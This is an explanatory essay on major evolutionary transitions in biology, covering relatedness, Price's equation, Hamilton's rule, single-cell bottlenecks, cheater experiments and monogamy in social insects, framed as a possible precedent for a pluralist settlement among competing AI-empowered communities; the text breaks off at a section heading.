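# Major evolutionary transitions as precedents for suppressing competition among lower-level units

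## What is a major evolutionary transition, and why compare it with a settlement among AI-empowered communities?

A major evolutionary transition is an evolutionary change in which units that once reproduced independently become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. The human body is the product of several such transitions. Its genes descend from molecules that once copied themselves separately, its cells from a merger of two kinds of microbe, and the body as a whole from single cells that stayed together after dividing. Ants, honeybees and termites went through a further transition, forming colonies in which most individuals raise the young of a few. Biologists group these events because they all raise the same puzzle of why competition among the parts almost ceased, even though any part that took more than its share should have left more descendants.

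Writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence describe a similar problem. If many communities with different values each control powerful AI, competition among them may erode those values, while a victory by one community may make its values permanent. Whether we can learn anything from biology here depends on how the evolutionary transitions worked.

### Selection within bodies and between them

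Natural selection acts on anything that multiplies, varies and passes its variations on. Whole animals do this, and so do the cells inside them. Cells divide, mutations make some of them different, and daughter cells inherit the mutations. Selection therefore acts among the cells within each body as well as among bodies. At both levels it favours units with higher fitness, which is the biologists' term for a unit's expected number of descendants.

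These processes can conflict. A skin cell with a mutation that keeps it dividing despite the usual signals to stop will, for a time, leave more daughter cells than its neighbours. If the result is a fatal cancer, the cell line dies with the body, and bodies less prone to such mutations leave more children. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* explains that theorists model this by splitting a part's fitness into its success against other parts of the same collective (the larger whole that the parts make up) and that collective's success against rival collectives. When selection between collectives grows so strong that the parts stop reproducing independently, a new individual has formed.

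Selection among cells is weak in a healthy body, mainly because every cell comes from one fertilized egg and so, mutations aside, carries the same genes. A liver cell leaves no descendants after the body dies, but the body's eggs or sperm carry copies of the liver cell's genes just as they would if the liver cell had made them. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, therefore sees no conflict of interest between the cells that build a body and the cells that produce the next generation. Survival trades off against reproduction, but the same balance is best for both kinds of cell.

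Relatedness, written *r*, measures how much more likely two individuals are to share a gene than two drawn at random from the population, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is certainty. Suppose a gene variant makes up 10% of the copies in a population, and an animal inherits it from its mother. A clone of that animal is certain to have the same maternal copy. A full sibling has a 50% chance of inheriting that copy, and if it inherits the mother's other copy instead, there is still a 10% chance of a match, which makes 55% in total. For a stranger, the chance is 10%. The sibling's chance is 45 percentage points above the stranger's, and the clone's is 90 points above, so *r* for full siblings is one half. A gene that leads its carrier to help close kin can therefore spread through the copies those kin carry, even if the carrier itself has fewer offspring.

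### Who defined the transitions, and which they are

Leo Buss opened the modern subject in 1987 with *The Evolution of Individuality*. Biologists had mostly taken the individual organism for granted, and Buss asked how it evolved. Buss argued that the orderly growth of an embryo reflects the outcome of past competition among cell lines, in which some lines forced others to become body tissue, which leaves no descendants in the next generation. Buss also placed the origin of bodies in a longer series, from self-copying molecules through cells to groups of kin.

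John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave this series of transitions its name in 1995, in a book, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, and a shorter article, *The major evolutionary transitions* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1995). In the article, they noted that theory gives no reason to expect lineages to grow more complex over time, and that the evidence does not show that they generally do. Some lineages nevertheless did, and a small number of transitions might explain this increase in complexity.

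Richard Michod then described how fitness changes during a transition. *On the reorganization of fitness during evolutionary transitions* describes cooperation as a transfer of fitness from the members of a group to the group as a whole. Mutants can exploit this transfer by sharing in the group's benefit without giving up fitness themselves. A group becomes an individual only once something resolves this conflict in the group's favour.

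West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) gave a stricter definition in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, with two conditions. First, units that could replicate independently before the transition can afterwards replicate only as part of the larger unit. They call this mutual dependence. Second, so little conflict remains inside the group that a biologist can treat it as a single organism with a single interest. The table follows their list.

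| Before | After | Relation among the parts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying molecules | A genome | Genes with different functions | All cellular life |
| Two kinds of microbe, an archaeon and a bacterium | The complex (eukaryotic) cell | Unrelated | The cells of animals, plants and fungi |
| Single cells | A multicellular body | One clone | Animals, plants, fungi, red and brown algae |
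| Solitary insects | A colony with workers | A family | Honeybees, leaf-cutter ants, higher termites |
| A host and a microbe or fungus | A partnership that neither can leave | Unrelated | Aphids and their *Buchnera* bacteria, leaf-cutter ants and the fungi they farm |

The two conditions are demanding, and some cooperative species fail one or both. Slime moulds of the genus *Dictyostelium* live as separate amoebae for many generations and gather into a many-celled body only in hard times. They fail both conditions because the amoebae can survive alone and the gathered body contains enough conflict for cheaters (units that take the benefits of cooperation but contribute less) to prosper. Social aphids have hardly any conflict, but their queens can still breed if the workers disappear. In *Melipona* bees, queens and workers depend on one another, but between 5% and 14% of individuals compete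 to become queens, most of them unsuccessfully.

Multicellularity evolved independently at least 25 times, according to *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, first among filament-forming bacteria more than two billion years ago. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in an article also titled *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, cites an older count of at least sixteen. Okasha warns against concluding from such counts that cooperating units tend to fuse if given enough time. Most lineages of bacteria and archaea never went through a transition, and they remain the most abundant life on Earth. Intermediate levels of cooperation may be stable rather than stages on the way to a transition.

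Biologists also disagree about how to analyze selection in these transitions. Some, including West and Bourke, ask how a gene benefits when its carrier joins a group, so they reason mostly from relatedness. Others, including Buss and Michod, ask when selection between groups overpowers selection within them. The biologist David Queller, reviewing the 1995 book, thought the subject needed both approaches. He credited Buss's approach with leading to the right questions, but thought Buss had gone wrong about the origin of bodies by neglecting the genetic calculations. This criticism has force because an embryo that grows from one cell contains little of the genetic variation that competition among its cell lines would require.

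### Two meanings of the term

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry used "major transition" in two senses. One is a change in how living things store and transmit information, such as the origin of the genetic code, the replacement of RNA by DNA as the store of genes, or the origin of human language. The other is the arrival of a new kind of individual, made of units that used to reproduce separately. Many events on their list fit both descriptions, but the origin of the genetic code and the switch to DNA are hard to describe as unions of former competitors.

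Queller remarked that the book could pass for two books bound together, one about inheritance and one about cooperation. Twenty years on, in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, Szathmáry replied that this was a "feature rather than a bug", though his revised list no longer had a separate entry for sex. Okasha suggests that the two subjects belong together because new individuals often need new channels of inheritance. When a liver cell divides, its daughters must also be liver cells, although they have the same DNA as a neuron, so complex bodies could not evolve until cells could pass on their type. Insect colonies similarly needed signals to coordinate thousands of separate bodies.

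Okasha accepts the link but still wants to keep only the sense that concerns new individuals, because "the way in which information is transmitted" is a murky phrase and a general theory is more likely to succeed if the events it covers resemble one another. West and colleagues also leave out the genetic code, sex and language. This choice affects how humans are classified. Szathmáry's revised list ends with human societies that have language, whereas West and colleagues don't count humans as a transition because they lack both mutual dependence and negligible conflict.

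The individuality sense is the useful one for studying competition among parts, because a new way of storing information can appear without any competitor giving anything up.

### Fraternal and egalitarian transitions

Queller also sorted the transitions by whether the partners are related. In a fraternal transition they are relatives, such as the cells of one clone or the sisters in an ant colony. In an egalitarian transition they are unrelated and often belong to different species, like the two microbes that combined to form the complex cell. Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, draw the same distinction between units that "stay together" after reproduction and units that "come together" after living separately.

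Relatives start out alike, so the first advantage of forming a group is usually size, and division of labour evolves later, whereas unrelated partners bring different abilities from the start. For example, the bacterial ancestor of the mitochondrion, the part of a complex cell that releases energy from food, already had its own chemistry when another cell engulfed it.

The main control on conflict also differs. Szathmáry names kinship for fraternal transitions and fairness in reproduction for egalitarian ones. Relatedness explains the difference. A worker ant that never lays an egg still passes on copies of its genes through the queen's other offspring, but a mitochondrion that stopped dividing for the good of the cell would get nothing comparable, because it is unrelated to the genes in the nucleus. Unrelated partners must each go on reproducing, and their interests coincide only to the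 extent that they reproduce together. If they separate and find new partners every generation, as the bobtail squid and its glowing bacteria do, they form no joint line of descent, and selection cannot act on the partnership as a whole.

By the same criterion, the genes in a genome form an egalitarian group, because they do different jobs and do not descend from one another as the cells of a clone do. Communities with different values would also be partners of different kinds.

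### Value drift and value lock-in

An AI-empowered community is a group of people, AI systems or both that shares values and uses advanced AI to pursue them. A state, a religious movement or a large population of copies of one AI system could be one. Suppose many such communities want different things and nothing restrains their competition.

Beren Millidge considered that world in a December 2025 talk, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). Millidge contrasts "AI monotheism", in which one system outgrows all others, with "AI polytheism", in which perhaps trillions of systems compete. The standard fear about AI polytheism comes from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. AI systems can copy themselves very quickly, so their numbers may grow until resources run short. Whatever a community then uses for leisure, beauty or care for the weak is unavailable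 for growth, so communities that devote less to such things outgrow the others. The result would be value drift, a change in a society's guiding values that comes from competition or chance rather than anyone's choice.

In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two versions of this fear that are often confused. The first is an arms race, which leaves every party worse off than a treaty would, so every party has a reason to want the treaty. In the second, harder case, good values are themselves a competitive disadvantage. Carlsmith assumes, for the sake of argument, that engineers can make AI systems pursue whatever goals their owners choose. A community with good values might then copy the strategy of its most ruthless rival and differ only in what it does with its winnings. Paul Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption.

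Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust", a value system whose only goal is to grow and consume as fast as possible. Locusts that reach a new galaxy might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next. A community that wanted the galaxy for some purpose could not do the same without defeating that purpose, and it has nothing to offer the locusts in exchange for restraint.

How much the example matters depends on facts that nobody has yet. One reader, replying to Carlsmith's transcript, put the chance that defence beats attack in space at perhaps 80%, and the expected loss from leaving locusts alone at roughly a fifth of the future's value. Millidge doubts that competition strips values away at all. Plankton compete about as fiercely as anything alive, yet no single type has displaced the rest. Human kindness and the urge to punish cheaters evolved under competition, because groups that cooperate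 beat individuals who do not. But Millidge attaches conditions, including roughly equal power and repeated dealings between parties that remember one another, and thinks that AI systems might break several of them. Even on the hopeful view, then, something must stop one party from outgrowing all the others combined.

If nothing does, the danger is value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes permanent, including the victor's mistakes. *The Value of Moral Diversity* singles out AI-enabled coups by small groups as an especially important form of power concentration to prevent, ahead of more diffuse forms such as rising wealth inequality. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson points out that lock-in could happen in two ways. An immortal power with stable values could take over the world, or values could drift through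 long competition in a stable environment until the fittest ones became permanent.

A pluralist settlement is meant to avoid both the risk of drift if the competition stays open and the risk of lock-in if someone wins it. It is an enforced arrangement under which communities with different values coexist and none may take over the others. Proposals differ over how much else it would regulate. The settlement would have to survive even if some communities benefited from its protection while secretly preparing to break its terms.

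Major transitions look like a precedent because units that could compete with one another almost stopped doing so, and in some lineages the arrangement has lasted for more than a billion years. The units did not always have to become alike; mitochondria, for example, still carry their own genes. The pattern may also extend beyond biology, since *Origins of evolutionary transitions* (Clarke, 2014) describes the process in terms that fit any level of organization and any material.

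## Why does competition inside a group undo cooperation?

Competition inside groups was probably a problem even for the first cells, which presumably began as groups of small molecules that copied themselves and shared the benefits of what they made together. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, asked why parasites did not ruin such groups. A molecule that used the shared products but contributed nothing could put more resources into copying itself, so its copies should have increased relative to the contributors until the cell stopped working.

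Darwin noticed the same difficulty in people. He wrote that high moral standards give a man little or no advantage over others of his tribe, but give the tribe "an immense advantage" over other tribes. *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology* (Wilson and Wilson, 2008) starts from this passage. Many later biologists overlooked the lack of advantage within the group. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards, who argued in 1962 that animals restrain their breeding so as not to exhaust their food, knew that selection within groups would often work against restraint, but assumed that selection between groups would usually be stronger. George Williams replied in 1966 that it almost never is. Either can be stronger, depending on the numbers.

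### Two groups of ten

In a simple example, two groups each contain ten individuals that reproduce by copying themselves. Group A has 8 cooperators and 2 cheaters, and group B has 2 cooperators and 8 cheaters. A cheater has 1 + 5*p* offspring, where *p* is the share of cooperators in its group, and a cooperator has one fewer because it helps others.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
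| Cooperators before | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 4 | 1 | 3.4 on average |
| Offspring per cheater | 5 | 2 | 2.6 on average |
| Cooperators after | 32 of 42 (76%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |

Within each group, cheaters leave more offspring on average than cooperators, so the cooperators' share falls. Yet the cooperators' share of the whole population rises from 50% to 57%, because group A produces 42 of the 60 offspring and most of those are cooperators. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

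George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, found an equation that separates the two effects. For groups that start at equal size, it reads:

*W* × Δ*P* = Cov(*w*ⱼ, *p*ⱼ) + E(*w*ⱼ × Δ*p*ⱼ)

- *P* is the share of cooperators in the whole population, and Δ*P* is its change over one generation.
- *W* is the average number of offspring per individual in the whole population.
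- *p*ⱼ is the share of cooperators in group *j*, and Δ*p*ⱼ is its change.
- *w*ⱼ is the average number of offspring per member of group *j*.
- E stands for the average over all groups.
- Cov stands for covariance, which is positive if groups with more cooperators also tend to have more offspring per member. To calculate it, multiply *w*ⱼ by *p*ⱼ in each group, average the results, and subtract the average of *w*ⱼ times the average of *p*ⱼ.

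The covariance is the between-group term, and the average that follows it is the within-group term. In the example, members of group A have 4.2 offspring on average and members of group B have 1.8, so *W* is 3. The between-group term is 0.36 and the within-group term is −0.16. Dividing their sum, 0.20, by 3 gives a rise of 6.7 percentage points. Selection between the groups added 12 points, and selection within them removed 5.3.

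The equation follows from the definitions of its symbols, so it holds for any population but predicts nothing until someone supplies the numbers. Matthijs van Veelen and coauthors compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts the comparison but thinks that a child learning football needs to know how a team wins. The equation shows that benefiting the group is not enough for cooperation to spread. If every group has the same share of cooperators, the covariance is zero no matter how useful cooperation is, and only the loss within groups remains.

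### Why the gain does not last

Suppose the two groups in the example go on breeding separately by the same rule. The overall share of cooperators rises to 64% in the third generation, then falls to 45% by the sixth. By then group A has outgrown group B so much that it contains nearly everyone, and selection between groups has almost no effect. Cheaters in group A still have one more offspring each than cooperators, so the cooperators' share keeps falling towards zero.

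Cooperation can last if groups keep re-forming or splitting into new groups that compete again, but the new groups have to differ in their share of cooperators. If the 60 offspring of the first generation mix and settle into groups that each contain 57% cooperators, the overall share falls to 49% in a single generation. It rises again if the new groups differ as much as the original two did.

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, tested this with two engineered strains of *E. coli*. Producers released a signal molecule that switched on a gene for antibiotic resistance in any cell it entered. Nonproducers had the resistance gene but did not make the signal. When the researchers grew mixtures of the strains in the antibiotic, nonproducers multiplied faster than producers in each mixture, but mixtures with more producers grew larger. When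 they then pooled ten mixtures, the overall share of producers had risen by about 10 percentage points on average, although it had not risen in any of the mixtures.

They also kept the groups different by diluting a mixture so heavily that each of 288 small wells started with very few cells. By chance, some wells got mostly producers and others mostly nonproducers. After growing the cells in the antibiotic, they pooled the wells, diluted again and repeated the cycle. Producers rose from 10% of the population to more than 95% within several rounds.

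The effect depended on timing. If cultures grow until they run out of room, those with 20% producers end up about as large as those with 80%, and the cooperative groups lose their advantage. The researchers also did all the mixing and diluting themselves. Outside the laboratory, these steps have to happen through the organisms' own way of life.

### Hamilton's rule

William Hamilton had approached the problem from the individual's side in 1964. Hamilton's rule states that natural selection favours helping if

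*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring that the helper gives up, *b* is the number that the recipients gain, and *r* is the relatedness between them. A gene for helping full siblings, for whom *r* is one half, spreads if the siblings gain more than two offspring for each one that the helper loses.

The rule also works for the two groups. Each cooperator raises *p* by a tenth, which gives every member of its group half an offspring more, so the total benefit *b* is 5. The cost *c* is 1. Because the cooperator shares in the benefit, *r* here is its average relatedness to the whole group, including itself. Two random picks from the same group, where the same individual can be picked twice, are of the same type 68% of the time, compared with 50% for two picks from the whole population. That difference is 18 percentage points out of a possible 50, so *r* is 0.36 and *rb* is 1.8, well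 above the cost.

If the groups had contained 7 and 3 cooperators instead of 8 and 2, *r* would have been 0.16 and *rb* only 0.8. Cooperators would have fallen from 50% to 48% of the population, even though cooperation was just as productive.

This calculation does not require the members of a group to share a recent ancestor. Kramer and Meunier (2016) explain in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* that biologists now use "relatedness" for any genetic similarity above the population average, though common descent is by far its most common source.

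### How selfish do members become?

Hamilton's rule gives a yes or no for a particular act of helping. A model that Frank (2003) sets out in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* yields an amount. In its simplest form, the fitness of individual *i* in group *j* is

*w*ᵢⱼ = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) × (1 − *z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is the individual's selfishness, from 0 to 1, and *z*ⱼ is its group's average. The fraction *z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ is the individual's share of the group's resources relative to the average member's, so an individual twice as selfish as the average gets twice as much. The factor 1 − *z*ⱼ is the group's output, which shrinks as its members put more into competing. *The evolution of competition and policing* (Brandvain and Wade, 2007) treats the model as a tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking more of it, until together they ruin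 it.

We can find the level at which selfishness settles by considering a population in which everyone has selfishness *z* except one individual, who is more selfish by a small amount *d*.

1. If the group average stayed the same, the individual's fitness would rise by *d*(1 − *z*)/*z*, because it takes a larger share of the same output.
2. The average does not stay the same. Members of its group tend to carry the same gene, so the average rises by *rd*, where *r* again includes the individual itself. This lowers its fitness by *rd*/*z*.
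3. The net change is *d*(1 − *z* − *r*)/*z*. It is positive while *z* is below 1 − *r* and negative once *z* is above it.

Selfishness therefore evolves towards *z* = 1 − *r*, and the group's output, 1 − *z*, ends up equal to *r*.

In a clone, relatedness (*r*) is 1, so members aren't selfish and the group produces as much as it can. When *r* is 0.5, roughly the value for a large family of full siblings, members are half as selfish as they could be and competition destroys half the output. When *r* is 0, members are as selfish as possible and competition destroys all the output. A group of strangers gets close to that point only if it is very large, because each member counts as part of its own group. Among ten strangers, *r* is 0.1 and competition destroys 90% of the output. All ten would do better if everyone held back, but a member that held back alone would mostly leave more for the others.

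The formula is crude. For instance, it assumes that competing harms an individual only by damaging its group. Brandvain and Wade instead modeled genes explicitly, tracking a variant that makes its carriers more competitive in families of full or half siblings. Selection between families always opposed the variant, and did so twice as strongly when the families were full siblings, who are twice as closely related as half siblings.

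### Are kin selection and multilevel selection the same thing?

Hamilton's rule follows a gene through the relatives of its carrier, which biologists call kin selection. Price's equation, as used above, adds up selection between groups and within them, which is multilevel selection. In the two-group example they give the same answer. Hamilton's *rb* − *c* comes to 0.8. *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution*, which applies both methods to a single model, rearranges that expression as

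(*b* − *c*)*r* − *c*(1 − *r*)

which in the example is 1.44 − 0.64. Multiplying both numbers by 0.25, the variance of cooperation in the population, gives 0.36 and −0.16, the two terms of Price's equation.

Kramer and Meunier report that most biologists therefore regard the two accounts as different ways of calculating the same change, but that the number of dissenters has grown. Gardner thinks the long quarrel between the camps was "largely over nothing". Wilson and Wilson, by contrast, want to rebuild the study of social behaviour on multilevel selection, and argue that biologists rejected group selection in the 1960s for reasons that later research has overturned.

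Other critics question the mathematics or its meaning. Martin Nowak and colleagues claimed in 2010 that Hamilton's rule almost never holds, and others replied the next year that the theory behind it is as general as natural selection itself. Van Veelen (2025) argues in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* that the version derived from Price's equation is always true, but so are many rival versions, each built on a different statistical model of how genes affect fitness. The *b* and *c* in a rule describe real effects only if its model fits the case. In the two-group example, they stay at 5 and 1 whatever the groups' make-up, so the simple rule fits. If two cooperators together achieved more than twice what one achieves, *b* and *c* would change with the population's make-up, which van Veelen takes as a sign that the model is wrong.

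A positive between-group term in Price's equation may not mean that groups are causing the change. If some groups happen to contain more fast runners, who escape predators without helping anybody, the term will be positive although the groups themselves do nothing. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies of such models, 68 of which discussed whether the two accounts are equivalent. Of these, 12 affirmed equivalence without reservation, 3 rejected it, and 53 either made it depend on the case or accepted the mathematics but denied that it settles what is causing the change. One of the two reviewers did all the sorting, so the exact counts may be unreliable, but outright rejection is clearly rare.

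Kramer and Meunier point out that the equivalence covers only cases in which a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. After a major transition, biologists may instead want to measure a group's fitness by how many new groups it founds, just as they count a body's children rather than its cells. But the two accounts agree that for cooperation to originate, cooperators must benefit other cooperators more often than they would by chance, or cheaters will replace them.

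### Two ways out

Frank's formula gives two ways to prevent this. One is to make the members' interests coincide by raising *r*, so that an individual that takes from its group is taking from others that carry copies of its own genes.

The other is to remove the benefit of selfishness. If every member receives the same share whatever it does, the fraction *z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ becomes 1 and only the group's output is left in the formula. An individual can then gain only by making the group more productive. Chromosomes are normally in this position, because they come in pairs and each member of a pair has the same chance of getting into an egg or sperm, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Frank ranks this repression of competition as the second major force in the evolution of cooperation, alongside kin selection. In a fuller version of his model, members can police one another at some loss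 to their own fitness.

*Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) defines enforcement as any action that evolved at least partly because it reduces selfish behaviour by partners. The paper gives examples at every level of life, including among unrelated partners, where kin selection cannot favour cooperation.

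## How do common descent and shared fate align the interests of the parts?

Biologists define the interests of a cell or a gene as whatever outcome would leave the most copies of its genes, including copies in relatives. Kinship can align these interests, and so can shared fate, in which units can gain descendants only if the whole collective does. Both kinds of alignment depend on particular features of the life cycle and weaken if those features disappear.

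### Starting each body from one cell

Nearly every animal begins life as a single cell, a stage that biologists call a bottleneck. The bottleneck sets relatedness among the new body's cells to 1. Mutations then lower relatedness slightly as the cells divide, until the next bottleneck restores it.

The bottleneck also stops cheaters from exploiting cooperators generation after generation, as Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024) explain in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*. The steps are easiest to follow in a species that reproduces by single-celled spores:

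1. A mutation makes one cell line contribute less to the body's tissues and more to its spores. The other cells still support the mutants, which therefore produce more than their share of the spores.
2. Each mutant spore grows into a separate body in which every cell is a mutant.
3. These bodies contain no cooperators to exploit, so they grow poorly and leave fewer offspring than normal bodies do.

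In the terms of Price's equation, the single-cell bottleneck turns variation within bodies into variation between them. If new bodies formed from a mixture of cells, mutants would have new cooperators to exploit in each generation.

Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, compared 168 species from 17 of the roughly 25 lineages in which multicellularity evolved. In 149 species, groups form when daughter cells stay with their parent cell, which makes the group a clone. In the other 19, separate cells gather into a group that may contain several clones. Nine of the 12 clonal lineages had become obligately multicellular, meaning that their cells can no longer complete the life cycle alone, but none of the five other lineages had. If clonality made no difference, the chance that all nine would be clonal is about 1 in 110.

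Clonal species also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells, which leave no descendants of their own. Their groups contained about 100 times as many cells, but group size varied so much that this difference could be due to chance.

Five non-clonal lineages are not many, and conflict may not be the only thing that limited them. Lewis Wolpert and Szathmáry suggested that cells with different genes might also fail to coordinate their development. In *Testing the coordination hypothesis*, Jahan, Scott and colleagues (2024) mixed ten strains of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* with descendants that had evolved for 30 transfers without ever forming a many-celled body, so selection had no opportunity to make these descendants better at cooperating or cheating. The mixtures moved towards light as well as expected and produced more spores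 than expected, but fewer cells both migrated and became spores. Poor coordination may therefore be part of the explanation, though the evidence is weak so far.

### Removing the bottleneck in the laboratory

When amoebae of the slime mould *D. discoideum* gather into a many-celled fruiting body, about 20% of them die to form a stalk, which lifts the other 80% into the air as spores. A strain can cheat by contributing less than its share to the stalk.

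In *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient to maintain multicellularity in Dictyostelium*, Kuzdzal-Fick, Fox and colleagues (2011) started 24 populations from a single strain. In each round, they spread out a million thoroughly mixed spores and let them hatch, feed and form fruiting bodies. Any new mutant was therefore likely to share a fruiting body with amoebae that lacked its mutation. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) reports that after 31 rounds, or about 290 generations, the amoebae in 19 of the 24 populations had evolved to cheat their ancestor when mixed with it. On average, 31% of the strains in a population could no longer form fruiting bodies on their own, and in one population 69% could not. The more of these strains a mixture contained, the fewer spores it produced.

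Such mutants might have spread for some other reason, such as being better at catching bacteria. To test this, Walker and colleagues examined a parallel experiment in which the amoebae never reached the multicellular stage, and found that the mutants hardly increased. The mutants' advantage must therefore have come mostly from the multicellular stage, and cheating is the most likely explanation.

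The original researchers also measured how often such mutations arise. They grew 90 populations for almost a thousand generations, repeatedly restarting each one from a randomly chosen colony so that selection had little effect. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, none of the 90 lost the ability to form fruiting bodies. Zero cases in almost 90,000 generations implies, with 95% confidence, a rate below roughly 1 in 30,000 per generation. The researchers calculated that the descendants of one amoeba could divide for at least 100 generations before such cheaters undermined cooperation, so even a colony the size of a blue whale would be safe. But the calculation covers only mutants that cannot form fruiting bodies, and a bottleneck does not protect the body in which a harmful mutant arises, as cancer shows.

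Fruiting bodies in the wild consist mostly of close kin, and the same laboratory found no strains that depended on cheating among the more than 2,000 it sampled there. Mixing wild strains does not always favour cheaters either. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) kept eight wild strains at high or low relatedness for ten rounds of fruiting, with twelve populations in each condition. One strain prevailed in every high-relatedness population and three in every low-relatedness one, but cheating did not account for the difference. Perhaps selection had already removed the most destructive cheaters from the wild strains, whereas the longer experiment gave new ones time to arise.

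In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) evolved populations at high and low relatedness under otherwise identical conditions, a comparison the slime-mould experiment lacked. They used *Neurospora crassa*, a fungus that grows as a network of filaments. Neighbouring colonies of the same strain normally fuse, and their nuclei then move through the shared network and compete to get into its spores. The researchers grew eight populations of a normal strain and eight of a mutant strain that could not fuse.

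After 31 transfers, or about 205 generations, the populations that could not fuse still produced as many spores as their ancestor. All eight populations that could fuse produced fewer, with an average threefold drop. Each of these eight contained a cheater, a type that grew slowly and made few spores by itself, but most of the cheaters outcompeted the ancestor when they started as a tenth of a mixture with it. Two of these cheaters lost this advantage in further tests with a strain they could not fuse with.

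Every population in the experiment passed through single-celled spores at each transfer, but this bottleneck protected cooperation only where the colonies that grew from the spores did not fuse. In the wild, recognition genes normally limit fusion in this fungus to close relatives.

Separation did not exclude every cheater either. Three of the eight populations that could not fuse contained low-yield types, whose shares rose from 4%, 12% and 48% to 10%, 28% and 53% over ten further transfers. Bastiaans and colleagues suggest that these types may have used enzymes or other products that leaked from their neighbours.

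Multicellular organisms do not seem to need a single-cell bottleneck in every generation. Many plants, fungi and simple animals can also reproduce by budding or from multicellular fragments. Howe and colleagues compared obligately multicellular species and found that those that always pass through a single cell had no more cells or cell types than the rest. An occasional bottleneck may suffice, but data on how often bottlenecks occur are too scarce to test this.

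### One queen and one mate

Insect colonies began as families rather than clones, so relatedness among the young was one half instead of 1. A daughter could stay and raise her mother's young or leave and raise her own. Bourke writes Hamilton's rule for this choice as

*b* × *r*(sib) > *c* × *r*(off)

where *b* is the number of extra siblings the daughter raises by staying, *c* is the number of offspring she gives up, and the two *r*s are her relatedness to siblings and to offspring.

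If her mother mates with only one male for life, both values of *r* are one half, so they cancel and selection favors staying whenever *b* exceeds *c*. (The two-for-one threshold in the previous section applied to helping siblings breed, which produces nieces and nephews rather than siblings.) In ants, bees and wasps, males develop from unfertilized eggs, so a female's relatedness is three quarters to her full sisters and one quarter to her brothers, which still averages one half.

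If the mother mates equally with two males, a daughter's average relatedness to her siblings falls to three eighths, and she must raise four siblings for every three offspring she gives up. With many mates, she must raise nearly two siblings for each offspring. Jacobus Boomsma therefore proposed that workers could evolve only where females mated for life with one male. Then even a slight advantage to helping would favour staying to help in every generation.

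E. O. Wilson argued instead that colonies evolved because group members survived and bred better than solitary insects, and that close kinship was a consequence. Hughes and colleagues (2008), in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, tested these ideas with data on the number of mates per female in 267 species of ants, bees and wasps. The species represented eight of the nine lineages in which these insects evolved colonies with workers. Using the species' family tree, the researchers inferred that the earliest colonial females in all eight lineages most probably mated with one male, and that multiple mating evolved later. Queens with an effective number of mates above two appeared only in species whose workers could no longer mate, and so could no longer leave to found their own colonies.

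This result contradicts Wilson's account, but the data cannot show whether single mating came before colonies or evolved alongside them. According to Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, Wilson also objected that the study left out many lineages that never formed colonies. His objection is reasonable, because the pattern would be weaker evidence if most solitary relatives also mated once. Boomsma (2025) in fact notes in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera* that no study has found multiple mating to be more than marginal in several groups of bees and wasps. Single mating alone can't explain why some lineages formed colonies and others did not, since *b* must also exceed *c*.

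Di Pietro, Oliveira and Wenseleers (2025), in *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, measured the benefit of helping in the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*. Early in the season, they removed none, about a quarter or about half of the new workers from each nest. In the 12 colonies that survived to breed, the number of males and future queens rose more than proportionally with the share of daughters that stayed, because early helpers raised further helpers. In a model based on these data, a gene for staying could spread if mothers mated with only one male, even if a helper was no better at raising young than a solitary female. If mothers mated with several males, the gene could spread only with unrealistically high productivity.

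Researchers still dispute whether monogamy was strictly necessary. In a simulation by Rees-Baylis and colleagues, mothers produced small offspring that did better as helpers, and workers evolved without strict monogamy. Da Silva (2024), in *Eusocial workers must evolve before maternal control*, replied that a mother gains nothing by producing small offspring unless they already tend to stay and help. Boomsma objected that the simulated conditions have not occurred in nature. On present evidence, monogamy made the transition much easier and probably preceded or accompanied it in every lineage tested, although other routes remain possible in theory.

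Even under monogamy, the interests of family members coincide less fully than those of cells in a clone, where it makes no genetic difference which cell reproduces. If the queen dies, a daughter that replaces her is related to her own offspring by one half, but she would be less closely related to a sister's offspring. Each daughter would therefore do better as the new queen, and Bourke identifies this as a conflict that existed when colonies first evolved.

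### Mitochondria from one parent

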